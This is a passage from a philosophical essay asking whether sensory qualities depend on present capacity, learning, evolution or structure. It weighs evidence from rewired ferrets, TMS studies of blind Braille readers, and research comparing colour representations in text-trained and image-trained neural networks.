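If we accept that the ferrets had visual qualities, the present-capacity accounts explain this directly, since the states in auditory cortex now help the ferrets detect lights. The learning account also explains it, because the ferrets had been using the rewired pathway since birth. The evolutionary account's prediction depends on whether the relevant function is that of the cortex or the retina. Auditory cortex evolved to process sound, which suggests that the ferrets should mistake lights for sounds. But the retina evolved to signal light, and a defender can say that cortex takes its function from the sense organ that supplies it. On the structure-only account, the visual maps in the rewired cortex could explain the change, though we don't know whether the states there came to resemble ordinary visual states in every way that matters.

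The experiment is evidence against the idea that a brain area's location alone determines its quality, but none of our five accounts includes that idea.

### Touch from the visual cortex

Blind people can say whether activity in a reassigned brain area feels like sight or like touch. Many use their visual cortex when they read Braille. Researchers can disrupt this activity with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head produces brief currents in the brain beneath it. Hurley and Noë describe a study in which TMS over the visual cortex caused people blind from an early age to misread Braille. Some said dots had disappeared or extra ones had appeared under their fingers. The same stimulation had no effect on touch in sighted people.

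In *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers*, Ptito and colleagues (2008) applied single magnetic pulses across the visual cortex of blindfolded sighted people and blind Braille readers, who had no reading task. The sighted people reported only phosphenes, which are flashes seen without any light. Some of the blind participants instead felt touches on their fingers, and which finger they felt depended in an orderly way on which part of the visual cortex the pulse reached.

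This is stronger evidence of deference than the ferrets provide, because the pulse bypasses the sense organs and the participants describe the result in words they learned in the ordinary way. Someone blind from birth might not recognise a visual quality, but she does know what a touch on her finger feels like, so she would be unlikely to mistake an unfamiliar visual quality for a touch on one particular finger.

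Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, found a similar effect after training participants to use a device that turns images into patterns of touch on the tongue. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* reports that TMS over the visual cortex then produced sensations in blind people's tongues. Blindfolded sighted participants learned the task equally well, but TMS produced no such sensations in them. Kupers and colleagues conclude that the quality of activity in a brain area reflects its new source of input.

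The learning account predicts this best, since the sensations moved to the tongue after people had practised with it. The narrow present-capacity account can also explain the result, because after practice the visual cortex helps blind participants tell patterns on the tongue apart. The sighted participants show that we can't assign a quality to a brain state by looking only at what the whole person can do. They could tell the patterns apart just as well, but presumably with other parts of their brains, so we wouldn't expect activity in their visual cortex to feel like touch.

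The view that mental qualities depend on evolutionary function has more difficulty with these results, because the visual cortex evolved for sight in the ancestors of blind and sighted participants alike. A defender could reply that it evolved to serve whichever sense supplies it with signals. But then both groups inherit the same flexible tissue, and only differences in their own lives explain why a pulse feels like light to sighted people and like touch to blind people. The orderly layout of the fingers helps the structure-only account, because it suggests that the states of the visual cortex have acquired the relations that touch states have to one another.

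Both the learning and the present-capacity explanations assume that the visual cortex really does help blind people to feel things. Several findings support this:

- Kupers, Pappens and Maertens de Noordhout (2007), in *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming*, found that repeated pulses over the visual cortex made blind readers commit more errors, while pulses over the main touch area did not.
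- *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes an expert Braille reader, also blind, who completely lost the ability to read it after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

However, activity in a brain area doesn't prove that the area contributes to the task. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, studied "S", a person with very poor sight who reads both enlarged print and Braille. Parts of S's visual cortex respond to Braille under the finger, but transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) indicated that they play no part in telling the characters apart. On a present-capacity account, that activity shouldn't have a tactile quality.

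### Flashes from touch, and five days in a blindfold

Some blind people have the opposite experience. In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people spent three months learning to identify shapes with a device that stimulates the skin. Seven of the blind participants said, without being asked, that they saw flashes of light that matched the touches, while none of the sighted participants reported flashes. Touch activated the visual cortex in these seven but not in the other blind participants.

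Here activity in the visual cortex kept its visual quality although touch was now driving it. The learning account predicts this only for people who could once see, because someone blind from birth has never learned to detect anything by sight. Such flashes in a person who had never seen would be good evidence for the evolutionary account, or for a structure-only account on which the visual cortex develops much of its structure without light. The narrow account has trouble explaining the flashes in anyone, because if the activity helps these people to identify shapes by touch, its quality ought to be tactile.

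Since both dominance and deference occur, a theory of qualities should explain when to expect each. Hurley and Noë consider the suggestion that a brain area takes on a new quality if its input changes early in life and keeps its old one if the change comes late. This fits the evidence from ferrets, the early blind and most amputees, as we would expect if early learning fixes qualities permanently. They find the suggestion incomplete, partly because of synaesthesia, in which some people see colours when they hear words. These people's colour area responds to speech but still produces colours. If the unusual connections are there from early in life, the area should, on this suggestion, have taken on an auditory quality.

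Hurley and Noë propose instead that a quality depends on the continuing interaction between brain, body and world, including how sensations change as a person moves. A Braille reader can slide her finger and feel the dots shift under it, so activity in her visual cortex changes with her movements as touch does. An amputee can't explore anything with her missing arm, so no comparable pattern replaces the old one. This account is closer to a present-capacity view than to a historical one, but the relevant capacity includes exploring things as well as telling them apart.

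In *we can use our visual cortex for touch*, Bownds (2008) quotes the results of an experiment showing how quickly a brain area can change its role in sighted adults. After five days in a blindfold, participants' visual cortex had begun to respond to touch, and TMS over it made them worse at recognising Braille characters. TMS did not have this effect on people who had not been blindfolded. Both changes disappeared within 24 hours of taking the blindfold off.

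The speed suggests that the blindfold uncovered existing connections, because five days is very little time to grow new ones. It also makes it possible, at least in principle, to distinguish the learning account from the narrow one, because these people had decades of seeing and less than a week of using their visual cortex for touch. If a lifetime of learning determines the quality, a pulse on the fifth day should still have produced flashes of light. If the present role determines it, the pulse should have felt like a touch on the finger, and like light again a day after the blindfold came off. Poorer Braille scores don't show which of these happened, but the participants could have reported what they felt.

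## What text-trained and image-trained networks have in common

On the structure-only account, a network could have colour qualities without ever processing a picture. Its internal states would only have to resemble one another in the same pattern as colour experiences. A language model, a network trained to predict text, might learn that pattern from what sighted people write, since they compare plums with aubergines more often than with lemons.

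### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested three language models trained only on text: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used the 18 most common names that 51 people had given to 330 colour chips. For every pair of names, they measured how similar each model's embeddings were and how similar the average colours were in CIELAB, a colour space whose distances roughly match the differences people see. They then compared the two sets of similarities.

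Their score is 1 if both tables rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A network processes its input in steps called layers, each with its own embedding. When the names appeared in ordinary sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored about 0.25, so the tables agreed about which of two pairs was more similar in roughly five cases out of eight, compared with four by guessing. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it was real, but it was coarse. Both tables put violet near purple and far from olive, but they didn't consistently agree on the order within such clusters.

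A second test is weaker evidence about the models than the comparison of tables, although its result seems much stronger. The researchers fitted a simple rule for converting embeddings into CIELAB coordinates, and it explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation in the chips' colours than it did with shuffled colours. But each chip's embedding was an average of the embeddings of the names people had given it. If 30 people call a chip red and 21 call it orange, its average lies between the model's "red" and "orange", in proportion to those answers. A rule that sends "red" to red and "orange" to orange will then put the chip in about the right place, wherever the model put the two words. Almost any 18 long lists of numbers would allow this, because the people who named the chips have already supplied the colours in between. That would explain why simple counts of which words occur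 near each other did nearly as well, at 70 to 72 points.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested five text-only models on people's descriptions of colours, such as "dark green" and "dull teal". On a different scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the match with CIELAB for 122 English descriptions peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in an early layer. By the last layer, from which the model predicts the next word, the match had fallen to between 0.08 and 0.17.

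Descriptions that contained a basic colour word matched much better, with peaks of 0.31 to 0.41, against 0.07 to 0.10 for the rest. Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic words evoke standard colour categories. The better match could also come from descriptions sharing words. The researchers averaged over the words in each description, so "dark green" and "light green" would get similar embeddings whatever the model had learned about green. In three of the five models, the match with the 122 descriptions peaked before the first step of processing, when a description is only a set of separate words.

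Ordinary colour words also can't supply a whole quality space. Loyola and colleagues take a CIELAB distance of about 2.3 as one just noticeable difference, and two samples called "green" can be many times further apart than that. A network that receives only such words has no separate state for most positions in a person's quality space.

### Colour codes and five other kinds of stimulus

Web designers specify colours more finely, with codes such as #FF0000, in which successive pairs of characters give the amounts of red, green and blue light. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave pairs of these codes to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for a similarity rating between 0 and 1. They did the same with descriptions of sounds and tastes, and averaged ten ratings for each pair. This is how well the best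 model's ratings correlated with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Stimuli | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only 0.46. The researchers could also use the ratings alone to reconstruct a colour wheel and a spiral of musical pitch in which notes an octave apart lie close together.

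The colour result needs more caution. The 14 colours came from a classic study, so the training text may have contained the human ratings. The data for pitch and consonants were new. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples. And because the codes give amounts of red, green and blue light, anyone who compares the digits can work out that #FF0000 is closer to #FF8000, an orange, than to #0000FF, a blue, without knowing how any of them looks. So the ratings show that GPT-4 can produce the human pattern of similarities, but not that its internal states have that pattern.

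GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its advantage over the other two models was about as large on pitch, taste and consonants as on colour, where images might be expected to help most. Marjieh and colleagues found that it beat the other models' average by 0.15 on colour, 0.16 on pitch and taste, and 0.14 on consonants. They attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

### What training on images adds

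Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked a different question in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, and so reached a different conclusion about images. They compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as emotion and how easy a thing is to imagine. The other eleven measured how far people experience the thing through each of six senses or through actions with each of five parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

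The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first seven scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily actions. All six of the comparisons on the senses and bodily actions that showed no such evidence involved GPT-4. GPT-4 also improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely connected with vision, and Gemini's improvement over PaLM followed the same pattern, though less closely. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations with people's visual ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

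This suggests that the images helped, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had also changed other things between the models and published few details. The result also provides little evidence about quality spaces, because a model can correctly rate flowers as highly visual without having any states in which orange lies between red and yellow.

A model's answers may not reveal everything in its internal states. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that people and 21 language models differ greatly in the properties they list for abstract concepts, but it also reports features related to the senses and the body inside Google's Gemma models. These internal features matter more to the structure-only account than the lists do.

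Networks that process images can come closer to human colour similarities, but many of them have also learned from language. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports that, of sixteen networks, the one that best matched people's similarity judgements was CLIP, which learned by pairing images with captions. Language also seems to distort the way networks arrange colours. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that models handling both images and text represent hues in a circle, with the hues we call green crowded together. People's judgements show some crowding of this kind too, so it isn't necessarily a fault.

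The measured match between a model and people can depend heavily on the analysis. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), GPT-4o's hue dimension had a correlation of only 0.32 with people's when the researchers summarised the model's similarities in eight dimensions. When they used ten dimensions and rotated the result to fit the human space, the correlation was 0.80. The information about hue was already in the similarities, but spread over more dimensions.

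### Whether the two kinds of network converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data develop increasingly similar structures as they become more capable. To test it, researchers give pictures to an image-trained network and the matching captions to a text-trained one. For each picture-caption pair, they list the ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance.

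Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that a prompt can change this overlap. They had Qwen3, a family of text-only models, continue each caption for 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the prompt told the model to "see" the caption, its embeddings shared more neighbours with those of DINOv2, a network trained only on images, and fewer with those of a network trained on sounds. Telling it to "hear" had the opposite effect.

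One caption was the name of a rice dish, nasi goreng Pattaya. Without a prompt to see, the model wrote about where the dish came from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard. With the prompt, it described fried rice and omelette, and the neighbours included other plates of food. Removing the sensory words from such descriptions reduced the overlap with the image-trained network. Adding ten random visual words to the captions also reduced it, so the overlap depended on the descriptions suiting the picture.

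This is good evidence that text-trained networks contain usable information about how things look. But food has moved closer to food here, which is a similarity of subject matter, not colour. The result also creates a difficulty for the structure-only account, because the neighbours depend on the prompt even when the weights and the caption stay the same. A defender of the account has to say which prompt, if any, reveals the relations that fix a state's quality.

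Other researchers question how much the networks converge. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons larger networks can seem more alike than they are. Longer embeddings raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and researchers often report only the best match between any two layers. If one network has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 pairs to compare, so a high score may be luck.

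To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that a picture of a castle might go with a caption about a fish, and calculated the best score again. They repeated this many times and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all of the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the uncorrected score for the overall pattern of similarities rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After the correction, the correlation was 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

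Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed a real trend. The best shuffled score tends to be higher for some networks than for others, so subtracting it can reverse the order of the models. In one family of language models, the subtraction changed the correlation between score and size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they compared middle or final layers chosen in advance. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question, which seems right, since the dispute is now about how to take the best of many scores.

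The measured overlap also depends on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) concludes that vision and language models share only coarse structure, partly because the overlap collapses in larger collections when the test still counts only ten neighbours. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping the count at ten makes the test stricter as the collection grows. A tomato's ten nearest neighbours might be assorted fruit among a thousand pictures, but all tomatoes in the same light among a million.

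Quality spaces depend on these fine distinctions. If two networks matched on every just noticeable difference between colours, they would match on the whole space. A coarse match on pictures of different subjects is much weaker than that. At present, a defender of the structure-only account can claim at most that text-trained networks have a structure roughly like colour space, with large parts missing.

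### People who have never seen colours

People blind from birth also learn a lot about colours through language. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults give virtually indistinguishable similarity judgements for perceptual words, including visual ones such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

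Blind people's knowledge of colour has gaps where language provides little information. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour has no function. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but none used colour to sort them into groups, so this knowledge didn't shape which ones they treated as similar.

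Blind and sighted people also differ in their judgements about animals. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind participants' judgements predicted 87 per cent of the variation in sighted participants' judgements about verbs for mouth actions, but only 37 per cent for birds. Blind participants also agreed with one another about birds much less than sighted participants did (0.19 against 0.44). We would expect more agreement among blind participants if language gave everyone who relied on it the same structure.

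Suppose a woman blind from birth learned exactly how similar every colour is to every other. She would know that orange is closer to red than to green, and her thoughts about colours would be related just as sighted people's colour experiences are. Few people would conclude that her thought about red has the quality red. A defender of the structure-only account can reply that only perceptual states count. This is reasonable, but it also rules out the embeddings of colour words, unless there is some reason to class those as perceptual when her thoughts are not.

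Colour blindness shows why the account needs a restriction like this. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that about 8 per cent of men of European descent have this condition. They confuse certain colours, such as red and brown, but share everyone else's language and culture and can name colours. A colour-blind man may therefore have two colour structures, a full one in his thoughts and a smaller one in his vision. When he looks at a red and a brown that he can't tell apart, knowing that they differ doesn't give his visual states two different qualities.

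### What shared structure would show

If future work found a perfect match between the colour states of a text-trained network and those of an image-trained one, the two would have the same colour qualities on the structure-only account, provided that account isn't restricted to perceptual states. On the other accounts, the match alone wouldn't give the text-trained network colour qualities, because its states haven't come to detect colours through learning or natural selection, and without an image input they don't let it tell colours apart now.

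Even on the wide present-capacity account, any qualities GPT-3's states had would depend on the sorting they enabled, not on the network's internal structure. If an engineer attached a camera that wrote colour codes, GPT-3 could perhaps sort coloured objects at once, and the camera would only deliver signals. But a network with a quite different internal structure that sorted equally well would qualify too.

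A perfect match is also easy to produce without a mind. To check their method, Loyola and colleagues treated the CIELAB coordinates themselves as embeddings, and the score was high, as expected. A file of coordinates has the structure of colour space, but nobody thinks it has colour qualities. Defenders can require that the relations hold among states that affect what a system does next. This excludes the file, but it adds a condition beyond structure.

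Theories on which a quality represents a stimulus face another problem, which doesn't arise on the structure-only account. In Lalor's example, correlations alone couldn't settle whether a duplicate's state represented cracks or shadows. Landau and Keren argue that a match between two networks, however close, can't settle what their states represent either.

If image-trained networks still had a finer colour structure than text-trained ones after every correction, their sensory past would matter as a cause, because training on images would have left them with different weights. But a defender of the structure-only account would expect different structures to have different qualities, and wouldn't have to add that the past is part of what a quality is.

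The brains of blind people show a difference of this sort. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind adults' brain activity when they think about things they can't perceive, such as rainbows, differs from their response to both abstract ideas, such as freedom, and things they can perceive, such as rain. Their lack of visual experience has left a trace in their brains as they are now, which similar judgements could hide.

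The opposite inference also fails. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes that if networks with and without sensory training show no measurable difference, there is little basis for claiming that such training matters to the questions at hand. That is fair if the question is which network better explains human behaviour. But anyone who accepts Dretske's verdict on Swampman already believes that two systems can be alike in every present respect while only one has mental qualities.

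### Equal structures with different pasts

The comparisons made so far vary history and structure together. An experimenter could hold structure equal in the following way:

1. Calculate a table of similarities for 330 colour chips from the light they reflect.
2. Train network A on pictures of the chips until its embeddings have the similarities in the table. Train a second network in the same way from different starting weights, to find out how much two image-trained networks differ anyway.
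3. Give network B only a nonsense name for each chip, such as "dax" or "wug", and adjust its weights until the embeddings of the names fit the same table.
4. Leave some pairs of chips out of the training and compare the networks on those pairs, at layers chosen in advance and at both coarse and fine scales.

If B is as close to A as the second image-trained network is, A and B have the same structure for practical purposes. Something like the third step already works on a small scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which language models matched people substantially better after further training on some human ratings of sensory experience.

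A and B would still differ in what they can do, since B has no image input. So the engineer would calculate connections that turn a picture of each chip into the state B already has for its name, without training B on pictures. B could then sort pictures of the chips the first time it received them. A and B would have the same structure and the same present ability, but only A would have learned from pictures. On the learning account, A's states would have colour qualities and B's would not, at least at first. On the structure-only account and both present-capacity accounts, A and B would be alike in this respect.

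B would still have a relevant history, because an engineer designed it, and on Shea's account deliberate design can give a part its function. Only a network formed by chance would have none. But the experiment would isolate the kind of history that the learning account depends on.

If A and B then performed identically on every test, this wouldn't refute the learning account, which implies nothing about such tests. But its defenders could no longer support it by citing the current differences between text-trained and image-trained networks. If A and B still performed differently, we should look for some feature of the present networks that was left out of the table. A frozen network's response to a picture depends on its weights and its input, so its training can affect that response only through the weights.
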